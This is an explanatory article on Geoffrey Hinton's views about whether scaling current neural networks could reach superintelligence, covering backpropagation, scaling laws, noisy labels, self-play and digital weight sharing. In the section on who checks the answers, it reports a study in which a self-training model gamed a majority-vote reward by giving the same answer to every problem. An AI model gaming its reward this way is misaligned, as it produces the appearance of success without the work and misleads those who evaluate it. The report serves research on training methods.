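# Geoffrey Hinton on whether scaling current AI architectures is enough for superintelligence

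## What Hinton has said about scale and new ideas

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that large neural networks of roughly the present kind may be enough to match and then exceed human intelligence, if developers keep making them bigger and train them on images, sound and video as well as text. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and worked at Google for about a decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

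Saying that scaling "may be enough" is weaker than saying it "is enough", and the difference matters for understanding Hinton's view. He has said several times that making models bigger achieved far more than he once expected, but he has also named things that current systems lack, sometimes in the same interview.

Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation it uses, while keeping the basic design. A new architecture means a change to that design or to the training objective. The debate is about whether scaling alone could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

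### Networks, weights and backpropagation

A neural network is made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable strengths of the connections between units, and they hold what the network has learned.

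On StarTalk (2026), a podcast hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, Hinton explained this by designing a bird detector by hand. Units in the first layer respond to short edges. One has positive weights on a column of three pixels and negative weights on the column to its right, so it stays inactive when both columns are equally bright and becomes active when the left one is brighter. In the second layer, one unit responds when two lines of edges meet in a point, which might be a beak, and another responds to a rough circle, which might be an eye. The third layer combines a beak and an eye in the right positions into a possible head. The last layer combines the evidence from heads, feet and wingtips to classify the picture as a bird or not. A good detector might need a billion connections, and nobody can set a billion weights by hand.

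The network starts with random weights and improves them through backpropagation, which works out in one go how every weight should change. The naive method is to nudge one weight at a time and keep each change that improves the answer, but this would take far too long with a billion weights that each need many changes.

The mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, applied repeatedly from the output back towards the input. In a toy network with two weights, for example, an input x = 1 gives a hidden activity h = w₁x, which gives an output y = w₂h. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.2. If the right answer is 1 and the error is defined as C = ½(1 − y)², the error is 0.32.

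- The error changes with the output at the rate y − 1 = −0.8.
- For the second weight, multiply this by h: −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.
- For the first weight, carry the −0.8 back through w₂, which gives −0.32 at the hidden unit, and multiply by x: −0.32.

Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. Raising the weights by a tenth of these amounts, to 0.532 and 0.44, moves the output from 0.2 to about 0.23. Real networks work on the same principle, but they add a non-linear step at each unit and repeat the procedure over enormous numbers of examples.

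Hinton credits the invention of backpropagation to several people who found it independently, among them Paul Werbos in the 1970s and David Rumelhart, with whom he worked in San Diego. In a 1986 paper in *Nature*, Hinton and Rumelhart's group showed that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations, including features that captured the meanings of words. Hinton described the demonstration, a miniature language model, on *Machine Learning*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab podcast hosted by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He turned two family trees into 112 three-part facts, trained a network on 104 of them to guess the last term from the first two, and kept eight for testing.

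### Transformers and other kinds of data

Today's language models learn in much the same way, by guessing the next word, but most of them use the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies mainly on a method called attention. The model represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a vector (a list of numbers). In every layer, the network compares each token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the others. The better the match, the more the other token contributes to the first token's new vector. In "the bank of the river", for example, "river" can shift the vector for "bank" towards the right meaning. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the written version of their Turing lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) wrote that attention makes networks more flexible because they can select which inputs to work on, wherever those are in the sentence.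 The transformer changed how information moves through a network, but the weights are still set by backpropagation.

A multimodal model learns from images, sound or video as well as text. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2024 podcast interview with Joel Hellermark, Hinton said that this would help most with understanding space and objects. He said a system that can see objects, reach for them, pick them up and turn them over will understand them better and need less language to do so. He thought a model could become very good from language alone, but that this would be harder.

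He also pointed to the mass of video on YouTube as training material, with models predicting the next frame instead of the next word. A text model can assign a probability to every word in a fixed list, but a video has too many possible continuations to list, and in 2021 *Deep Learning for AI* described representing them properly as essentially an unsolved problem. Using more kinds of data can therefore require new methods as well as bigger machines.

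### What a scaling law predicts

That larger networks do better was at first a rule of thumb. Scaling laws made it a formula. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained over 400 language models of different sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the average error at guessing the next token (a word or word fragment), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The middle term is the error added because the model is too small, and the last term is the error added because it was trained on too little text.

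The team estimated a at 0.34, so a model with ten times the parameters has its size term multiplied by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46, a cut of about 54%. Each further tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left.

Such a cut matters only if the term was large to begin with. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. With the constants that Hoffmann's team published, its error is roughly 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. By this estimate, ten times the parameters would have lowered the error only to 1.97, while ten times the text would have lowered it to about 1.88, so GPT-3 was limited far more by the amount of training text than by its size.

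The law describes one stage of training, and developers have since added others, such as training by reward. It also predicts error at guessing text rather than intelligence, and no value of L marks the point at which a model can do original science. But it explains the confidence of those years. Hinton said on StarTalk that a company could work out in advance what improvement it would get by spending $100 million on a bigger model with more data, and decide whether that was worth the money.

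### From "start again" to "basically right"

In September 2017, a few months after the transformer paper appeared, Hinton was doubtful about backpropagation. Axios interviewed him at a conference in Toronto, and Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduced part of the report. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. He thought real progress would probably require entirely new methods and would depend on some graduate student who distrusted everything he had said. Other scientists at the conference disagreed and expected backpropagation to remain central. Nearly every well-known advance in AI relied on this technique from the 1980s, according to MIT Technology Review (2017).

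Hinton seems to have expressed two doubts about backpropagation together in the interview. WPI, a university in Massachusetts, summarised him as suspecting that it was too unlike the brain and that it could not keep moving the technology forward. He has kept the first doubt. In 2024 he told Sana that the question he would work on was still whether the brain does anything like backpropagation. He has dropped the second doubt. By 2026 he was saying on StarTalk that backpropagation had turned out to be "the magic answer to everything", given enough data and computing power.

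The change was already visible in October 2020, when he spoke at a conference held by MIT Technology Review. The magazine published the interview as *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) and quoted him in the headline: "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.) The headline left out the rest of his sentence, which changes the meaning, because he expected that there would have to be "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the transformer as an example and thought the field needed "a bunch more" breakthroughs of that kind, above all to get large vectors of neural activity to carry out reasoning.

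He also wanted larger networks and more data. The human brain, he said, has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, against GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. He called GPT-3 a thousand times smaller, though his own figures give a factor of about 570. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, but it shows his reasoning. GPT-3 could write plausible text while still tiny beside a brain, so networks seemed to have a lot of room to grow.

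The firmest statement against scale alone came in July 2021, and Hinton signed it together with LeCun, who later became one of the best-known critics of the view that language models lead to human-level AI. The three authors of *Deep Learning for AI* first gave scaling its due. More data and more computation generally made systems work much better, and GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They expected further growth to improve existing systems a lot. But current deep learning, they wrote, had fundamental deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They listed three:

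1. **Learning from little experience.** Networks needed too many labelled examples, and systems that learned by reward needed far too many trials. People generalise well from much less.
2. **Coping with change.** Networks were less robust than people when conditions differed from those in training. The authors noted that performance tends to drop when a system leaves the laboratory for the field.
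3. **Deliberate thought.** Deep learning did best at perception and other quick, effortless tasks. Its use for tasks that take a conscious sequence of steps was "still in its infancy".

The complaint about examples rests on how little information each label or reward carries. A label that picks out one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, so a label from a thousand categories carries at most about ten. A reward carries only a few bits. Images, sound and video carry vastly more, so Hinton and his co-authors put their hopes in networks that learn by filling in missing parts of raw data. They also suggested design changes, including groups of units that stand for whole objects, networks that discover causes, and fast intuitive networks that guide a slower search, as in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

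That sentence fits what Hinton had said by himself nine months earlier, so there is little reason to treat it as a concession to his two co-authors.

The complaint about deliberate thought has become outdated the fastest. On StarTalk, Hinton described how developers had trained language models to reason in words before answering, and said that some models now win gold medals in mathematics. These models are large, and Hinton had expected size to help. But training them to write out their thoughts was also a change in method, so the progress does not show that size alone would have been enough.

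Hinton spoke most favourably of scale in the 2024 Sana interview, when discussing his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever used to preach that making a network bigger would make it work better. Hinton had thought this "a bit of a copout" and believed that new ideas would be needed too, but in the interview he said, "It turns out he was basically right." He said ideas such as transformers had helped a lot, but what counted was "really the scale of the data and the scale of the computation". He and his colleagues had expected computers to become perhaps a hundred times faster, but they became more like a billion times faster. He said they had looked for clever solutions to problems that bigger machines and more data would have solved.

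He said much the same to Mitchell in the interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab, after his Nobel Prize. In the mid-1980s his group thought backpropagation had solved everything. He now believes that it had, and that "we needed more data and more compute". He considered better kinds of unit less important, and said transformers "had to be invented to make it really efficient".

The 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, is a good test of this reading, because Hinton was on the winning team with Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. The best rival systems had stalled at error rates of around 25%, while the team's network got about 15 or 16%. Its new tricks included dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but Hinton estimated that dropout improved the result by only about one percentage point. *Deep Learning for AI* gives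 most of the credit to a million labelled images, collected by Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, and to Krizhevsky's fast code for graphics processors. The network was basically of a type that LeCun had been developing for years. Data and computing power made the difference in 2012, as Hinton says, but they did so with a design that someone first had to invent, one suited to images because it looks for the same small features all over the picture.

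Making training "efficient" also matters more than Hinton's summary suggests. Because a lab's budget is limited, a design that learns twice as much from the same computation is worth as much to the lab as doubling the computation. Ideas that make training more efficient can bring a result decades sooner, so part of the credit given to scale belongs to the ideas that made it affordable.

The remark about Sutskever is also only a judgement on the past. Size explains most of the progress up to 2024, but that does not settle whether it will explain the rest. Hinton does expect larger models to reason better, but he was careful when Hellermark asked him what was still missing. He said that learning through self-play, as AlphaGo did, "may well be a missing component", though he did not think it entirely necessary. He was surer that AI would need something like fast weights in the long run. These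 are temporary changes to connection strengths that brains use as short-term memory and current models lack.

### "An open question"

The hosts of StarTalk put the question to Hinton most directly in February 2026, when they asked whether simply adding connections, up to the brain's 100 trillion, would carry AI past human thinking. He replied that for quite a few years every increase in size and data had brought a predictable improvement, but "it's an open question whether that's petering out now." Returns diminish, he explained, when the data run out. The Chinchilla formula also implies this, since a model that grows while its training data stay fixed soon has little left to gain. Hinton expected some networks to escape the limit, particularly those that can generate their own training data.

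This is much more cautious than "scale is all you need", and he said it three years after he began warning, in early 2023, that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. His alarm about AI is separate from his view of scaling, since someone can expect machines to overtake people and still be unsure whether scaling current architectures will be enough.

Other people's summaries of Hinton tend to be firmer than he is, and they don't all lean the same way. The 2020 headline suggests that he thinks the problem is solved. Workday, a software company, described a later public conversation between Hinton and Hellermark as being about why labs "must drop ubiquitous scaling", but that phrase is Workday's own. The words it quotes from Hinton are about choosing training text more carefully, because nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. The investor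 Jordan Jacobs, who moderated a discussion between Hinton and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, listed "moving beyond the Transformer" among its topics in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025), but quoted nothing that Hinton said about it.

In his long interviews with Sana, Stanford Digital Economy Lab and StarTalk, Hinton never says that scaling the current architecture is enough for superintelligence. He sounds most certain when he talks about neural networks in general or about training them with backpropagation, and both leave room for designs that do not exist yet. He told Tyson he suspects that AI "will get better than us in the end, at everything", but probably in one area at a time.

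## Why he expects larger models to reason and outgrow their data

Hinton expects language models to become more capable than the people whose writing they learn to imitate. He argues that predicting text well requires understanding it, that a network can become more accurate than the examples it learns from, and that video and physical experience add knowledge that text lacks. When human data run short, he expects models to generate more data by reasoning. This last idea matters most for superintelligence and also looks the least like scaling.

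### Predicting the next word

In the Sana interview, Hinton compared language models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which counted three-word sequences. After "fish and", it suggested the word that most often came third, probably "chips". It could not suggest anything after a pair of words that never appeared in its text. More text would not cover every sequence, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion of them.

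A neural language model uses vectors instead of such a table. It combines the vectors of the words so far to predict a vector for the next word, and then the word itself. The numbers in a vector act as features of the word. Hinton's example on StarTalk was "cat", whose features might include being animate, furry, a predator and a possible pet. "Dog" shares most of them, so much of what a model learns about cats carries over to dogs.

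When the text so far is a question, the next word is the first word of the answer. Hinton claims that a model cannot predict that word well unless it has understood the question: "you're forcing it to understand by making it predict the next symbol." Some answers also depend on intermediate steps, so training a model to predict them should produce some reasoning, and he expects larger models to reason more.

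He traces this account to the family-tree network he built in 1985. He trained it on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English or that Charlotte was his sister. The signal then passed through a layer of only six units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, Hinton recalled that after training he could read a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family from these numbers.

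Such features let the network work out facts that were not in its training data. If asked who Colin's mother is, it can use the features that Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, and that a mother is one generation up. The answer must therefore be an English person in the middle generation, and the remaining features narrow the choice to Victoria. Hinton's *Learning distributed representations of concepts* explains that counting which names occur together would fail here, because training never paired the person in a test question with the right answer. In the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton presented this small network as uniting two theories of meaning, one that a word's meaning is a set of features and the other that it is the word's relation to other words. The network used the relations to learn the features.

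The family trees are good evidence that prediction can produce something like understanding, because Hinton knew exactly which facts the network had not seen, but they don't show that it always does. On StarTalk he described a puzzle about the age of a captain whose boat carries 35 sheep. Many children answer 35, and he said that AI systems sometimes make similar mistakes. In ordinary text, a shortcut often predicts the next word as well as understanding would, and in those cases training does not favor understanding.

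Hinton was once less sure. In about 2011 he, Sutskever and another student, James Martens, trained a network to predict Wikipedia one character at a time. He told Hellermark that it seemed to understand, but they "could never quite believe" that it did. He later made a stronger case from grammar, pointing out to the political scientist Yascha Mounk that language models start with no innate knowledge of language and end up knowing grammar extremely well, which the linguist Noam Chomsky considered impossible. The models' success shows that a learner can learn grammar from examples alone, but not that children do, because the models read far more text than any child hears.

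### Compression and analogy

Hinton expects creativity to come from the same process. A model has to fit an enormous amount of text into a limited number of weights, and it saves room by encoding only once what many facts have in common. His example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, which most people can't answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, replied that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, just as a bomb generates neutrons faster as the number of neutrons grows.

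In both a compost heap and an atom bomb, growth is proportional to the amount already there, at least early on. If x is the extra heat in the heap or the number of neutrons in the bomb, then dx/dt = kx, so x grows as eᵏᵗ. A model that has encoded this pattern needs to store only the differences between the two, such as the value of k. Hinton thinks large models have done this for hundreds of subjects and have found analogies that people have missed.

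One good answer is weak evidence for that, since the comparison may have been in GPT-4's training data. The family-tree network was a fairer test. The compression argument is also in some tension with the case for bigger models, because a larger network trained on the same text is under less pressure to compress it. That pressure lasts only if the data grow along with the weights, as they also should according to scaling laws, but the supply of human text is finite.

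### Beating the teacher

Hinton's evidence that a network can outdo its training data comes from an experiment with handwritten digits. He told Hellermark that he trained a network on examples in which half the answers were wrong, and that its error still fell to 5% or less. He compared the network to a student who ignores the half of an adviser's claims that are rubbish and ends up smarter than the adviser.

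The published result is better than he remembered. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan, Hinton and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of digits. They replaced a fixed share of the training labels with other digits chosen at random. They did this once, before training, so the network could not average away a mistake by seeing the same image again with the right label. Then they tested a small network on 10,000 new images with correct labels.

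| Wrong training labels | Chance of the right digit | Chance of each wrong digit | Information per label | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.32 bits | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.74 bits | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 0.06 bits | 8.23% |

The middle columns show why this happens. When half the labels are wrong, the errors are spread over nine digits, so each wrong digit gets only about 5.6% of the labels. Among many images that look like a 7, "7" is still by far the most common label. The network could reproduce the wrong labels only by memorising individual pictures, so it does best by learning what similar images share and giving their most common label. Even with 80% wrong labels, the right digit is more than twice as common as any other. At 90%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the network can't learn the right one from the labels.

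Errors make labels less useful, and Guan and colleagues estimated by how much from the information in each label. By their calculation, 60,000 labels that are 80% wrong should be worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result. By the same formula, a label from a teacher who is wrong half the time is worth about 22% of a correct one. A large quantity of data can therefore make up for poor quality, which is encouraging for training on internet data.

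But the errors have to be random, as the paper notes. If every teacher mistook a 7 with a crossbar for a 1, the most common label for such images would be wrong, and the network would learn the mistake. People often make the same errors because they copy each other, learn from the same textbooks and are subject to the same illusions.

In the paper's main experiment, eye doctors graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and two doctors agreed on the grade only 55.4% of the time. The researchers trained a network to predict each doctor's opinion separately and then combine the predictions, giving some doctors more weight than others. Its error was 20.58%, compared with 23.83% for a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. Three specialists set the correct grades by discussion, so a mistake that all three shared would have counted as the right answer.

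Hinton's story of the clever student seems to conflict with his remark on StarTalk that a program which imitates Go experts is "never going to get that much better than the experts". The two claims are compatible if imitation can remove the experts' individual slips but cannot supply ideas that none of them has. AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 illustrates the difference. Experts first thought it a mistake and later called it brilliant. DeepMind put the chance that a human would have played it at about one in 10,000, so a network that learned to give the most common answer would have treated it as noise.

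### Seeing and handling things

People never write down some of what they know about space and objects, so multimodal models could learn things that text lacks. Hinton notes, however, that GPT-4 could answer some spatial questions before it had any training on images. A robot that picks up a cup and tips it also learns what its own action caused, which it could not learn by watching, and each attempt produces a new example. Hinton also finds it plausible that people learn much as these models do, by predicting what they will see or hear next.

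This would ease the shortage of data, though physical experience accumulates slowly compared with text. It may not solve the deeper problem that models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that robots can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated training, but that learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seems "very out of reach". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, he said, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which they also learn from few examples. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

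### Learning from its own reasoning

To go well beyond human experts, Hinton relies on self-generated training data. His model is AlphaGo and its successors. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, is the clearest case because it used no human games at all. It repeated one cycle millions of times:

1. The network takes in the board and gives a probability for each move, along with a forecast of who will win. These are its intuitions.
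2. A search explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by the intuitions, and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new, better set of probabilities.
3. The program picks its move from these and plays on until the rules decide the winner.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring the first set of probabilities closer to the second, and the forecast closer to the actual result.

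AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages large weights. In this formula, v is the network's forecast of the result, z is the actual result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the search's move probabilities. If the network gives a move 10% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the 10%. The next search then starts from better move probabilities, which helps it find better moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

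Hinton thinks people also use reasoning to correct their intuitions, and he told Hellermark that language models would have to start doing the same. On StarTalk he said a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion and find that it does not believe the conclusion. Something must then be wrong, and the model can learn from that without any new data.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to "whales are mammals" and 90% to "all mammals breathe air", but only 30% to "whales breathe air". If the first two figures are right, the probability that both statements are true is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80%, so the third should be at least 80% too. The model could fix the inconsistency by raising the third figure or lowering one of the others. Hinton adds that the reasoning may also be wrong.

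He believes that Gemini, Google's family of models, is already starting to work like this, and says that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agrees with him about the method. By May 2026 he was even more confident. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported him saying at a conference that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". He gave mathematics as the best example, because an AI system can propose its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures.

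### Sutskever's age of research

Hinton had come to share Sutskever's faith in larger models, but in November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", after an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He expected human text to run out and did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

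Hinton and Sutskever agree that human text is limited, but Sutskever has more doubts about self-play. He once found it attractive for the same reason as Hinton, because it turns computation into training data. However, he told Patel that the usual form, in which agents compete, was "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thought self-play had found a place in related methods, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

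His larger worry was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he thought current models were more like the first. More self-generated practice may not help, because it could amount to giving the first student another 10,000 hours.

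In 2026, Hinton answered the point about data better than the point about generalisation. On StarTalk he compared a network that makes its own training data to a plutonium reactor that makes its own fuel. He also expects that correcting inconsistencies will improve a model's beliefs in general. This improvement would be a form of generalisation, but it depends on whether the corrections are right.

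### Who checks the answers

AlphaGo Zero's corrections were reliable because the rules of Go were exact and decided every game. A contradiction gives a language model much less information. It shows that some belief is wrong but not which one, and a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. If a model's errors are scattered, most of them will clash with many true beliefs, and the method should find them. Misconceptions that run throughout the training text will tend to support one another, which makes them harder to find. The same limit applied to the digits.

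Experiments on language models suggest that an outside check makes a large difference. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model invent and solve programming puzzles, while ordinary software ran the code to check the answers. They supplied no human-written problems for this stage of training. A version that started from a coding model improved its average score on mathematics tests by 15.2 percentage points. That model had already learned from a great deal of human text, so the experiment shows that self-training can add to human data, but not that it can replace it.

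Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues removed the outside check in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their model answered each mathematics problem many times and earned a reward whenever an answer matched the majority. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. With longer training its accuracy collapsed, because it learned to give the same answer to every problem, which guaranteed agreement. Hinton's proposal compares different beliefs instead of repeated answers and may be harder to cheat, but a model could still avoid most contradictions by making few definite claims.

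*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* which found that training on a model's output without any check may gradually erode performance. It also describes a way to contain the damage. Rare cases are especially vulnerable. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 of a model's sentences and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that none will contain the phrase, in which case the new model cannot learn it.

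Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from the world itself. Their objection is weak in mathematics, where a proof checker can provide the feedback that the rules provided in Go. It is much stronger in medicine or economics, where a conclusion may follow from a model's beliefs but still be wrong, and only a slow experiment can reveal the error.

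### Whether this is still scaling

AlphaGo Zero used a familiar type of network trained by backpropagation, but the network learned to match the results of its own search instead of human experts' moves. Hinton proposes a similar change for language models, from predicting what people wrote to agreeing with the model's own reasoning. That is a new training objective, so it goes beyond scaling in the strict sense, even if the transformer stays the same.

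Sutskever also found the boundary blurred. Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade and learns relatively little from each attempt. He told Patel that someone who finds a better way to use that computation might ask, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He expected gains from value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as AlphaGo Zero's forecast did.

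In Go, the new method came first, and scale then made it powerful because more computation allowed more games and deeper searches. Language models are in a similar position in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. For most other subjects, someone still has to find a reliable check that is practical to use millions of times.

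## Why he thinks digital machines could overtake the brain, and how soon

A failed hardware project did much to change Hinton's mind about AI in early 2023. In his last couple of years at Google he tried to run large language models on low-power analog hardware, and he told Sana that he never made it work. But through the attempt he came to appreciate digital computers, because identical digital copies of a model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do.

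### Analog hardware and mortal knowledge

Hinton wanted to save electricity. He compared the brain's 30 watts with the power used by a large digital system, about a megawatt, which is more than 30,000 times as much. Analog circuits use less power because they multiply and add through the physics of the circuit. If a voltage V represents a unit's activity and a conductance G (a measure of how easily current flows) represents a weight, the current is G × V. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the total current is the weighted sum, which a digital chip has to calculate by switching many transistors.

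No two analog components are exactly alike, so a network that learned on one device would come to rely on that device's quirks, and its weights would be useless on another. Hinton thinks brains have the same problem. He calls people mortal in this sense, because the knowledge in a person's neural connections dies with the person. A digital model's weights are numbers, so engineers can save them, scrap the computer, load them onto a new one and get exactly the same behaviour.

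At an October 2023 panel discussion at MIT, Hinton described an epiphany in which he came to believe that digital models were probably "just a better form of intelligence" (transcript from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines; CBMM, 2023). He said evolution could not produce this form of intelligence because it needs too much energy, so people had to build it.

### How copies share what they learn

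Weight sharing between copies repeats a short cycle:

1. Engineers load the same weights onto many machines.
2. Each copy works through different data and uses backpropagation to find how every weight should change.
3. The machines average the proposed changes, weight by weight.
4. Every copy applies the average, which makes all of them identical again.

Suppose two copies of a model both have a certain weight set to 0.40. One copy computes a change of +0.04 from its data and the other computes −0.02, so the average is +0.01 and both copies move to 0.41. For a single step, this gives the same result as one model learning from both sets of data at once, provided the sets are the same size. A thousand copies that each read a thousand pages can learn from a million pages in roughly the time one copy takes to read a thousand. Developers already train large models this way. The gains shrink as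 developers add copies, because the average soon becomes accurate enough that more copies hardly change it.

People have to share knowledge through sentences. A listener works out how to change their own connections so that they would have said the same thing, which Hinton calls distillation and considers very inefficient. A sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 20 × log₂(50,000), or about 310 bits, and usually much less because many words are predictable. Copies of a model that exchange a trillion weights at 16 bits each share 16 trillion bits, about 50 billion times as much. Most of that may be redundant, but even if only one bit in a thousand contained something new for the other copies, a single exchange would carry as much information as about 50 million sentences.

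Models that are not identical can use a better form of distillation than people can. According to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of an October 2026 podcast interview, Hinton explained that a small model can learn from all the probabilities a large model gives to possible answers. These hold much more detail than the large model's final answer. He compared the large model to a larva, which feeds, and the small one to the adult insect, which spreads.

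### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton also told the MIT panel that models store much more knowledge than the brain in far fewer connections. He said GPT-4 held about 10,000 times as much knowledge as a person. If a model with that much knowledge had a trillion weights, a hundredth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, each weight would hold a million times as much as a synapse. This estimate is very rough, because there is no unit for knowledge and the count leaves out everything a person knows about seeing and moving.

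He allowed that the models might store more just because they have had more experience. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has about 40,000 synapses for every second of life. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens for every weight. A brain has to learn from little experience using many connections, whereas a model has to fit a lot of data into few weights. Storing so much in so few weights shows that backpropagation is good at the model's problem, but not that it would be better than the brain's own learning method at the brain's problem.

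Hinton thought people had exaggerated the brain's lead in learning from few examples, because they compared an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. A large model that has already learned a lot can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and he saw much less difference between it and the undergraduate. Sutskever's 2025 complaint that models generalise far worse than people directly contradicts this. The comparison is also imperfect because examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so it doesn't retain the new skill as the undergraduate would.

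Hinton told the panel that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but said, "I no longer really believe that." He even suspected that the brain learns by something "dumber" than backpropagation. This removed one of his old reasons for expecting current networks to stall, since being unlike the brain would no longer be a defect in itself.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

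The main objection is that these are advantages in storing and sharing knowledge, which don't by themselves show that digital machines will reason better than humans. A thousand copies that pool their weights become one model, which still has any blind spots left by its data and training.

Two other members of the MIT panel described what they thought machines lacked. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, agreed that machines can share what they learn in a way people can't. But he said no machine came close to "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the result. He argued that correlations are enough for prediction, but that changing the world requires knowing causes, which a machine can learn only by carrying out experiments. Hassabis distinguished between blending known examples, extending them (as AlphaGo did with move 37), and true invention, such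 as inventing Go itself. He thought the models of 2023 could not truly invent, but he expected later ones to.

Perona's example has dated quickly, at least for experiments that run on a computer. In the 2026 podcast interview, Hinton described returning to the wake-sleep algorithm, a training method he had worked on 30 years earlier. He discussed a half-formed idea with GPT, which pointed out a problem, proposed an experiment and ran it on a small dataset. It then recommended a larger dataset and had the result within minutes. A graduate student would once have taken a week. Hinton still chose the problem, and he could draw on decades of research to judge the results.

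Hinton thinks knowledge leads to reasoning through analogy, since a model that knows many fields can connect ideas that no specialist would. Lichtenberg reported that, on the morning of Hinton's May 2026 talk, an AI had proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. This is the kind of discovery we would expect if Hinton is right, and it is better evidence than the compost heap example because the proof was new. But it applied existing mathematics in an unexpected place, which makes it closer to move 37 than to the invention of Go.

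Weight sharing could also improve reasoning if many copies of a model tried different lines of thought and pooled the ones that worked. This would require a reliable way to tell which ones worked.

### Fast weights

Hinton thinks the brain has little left to teach AI, with one large exception, which is that synapses change on many timescales. Current networks change on only two. Their activities change with every input, and their weights change slowly during training. He thinks AI will eventually need more timescales.

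Hinton gives the example of somebody unexpectedly saying the word "cucumber". If the listener hears faint words through noisy headphones five minutes later, they will be better at recognising "cucumber" than before. Neurons cannot have been repeating the word throughout, because the brain doesn't have enough of them to do this for everything it has recently heard. Hinton concludes that the memory lies in fast weights, which are temporary changes to the synapses.

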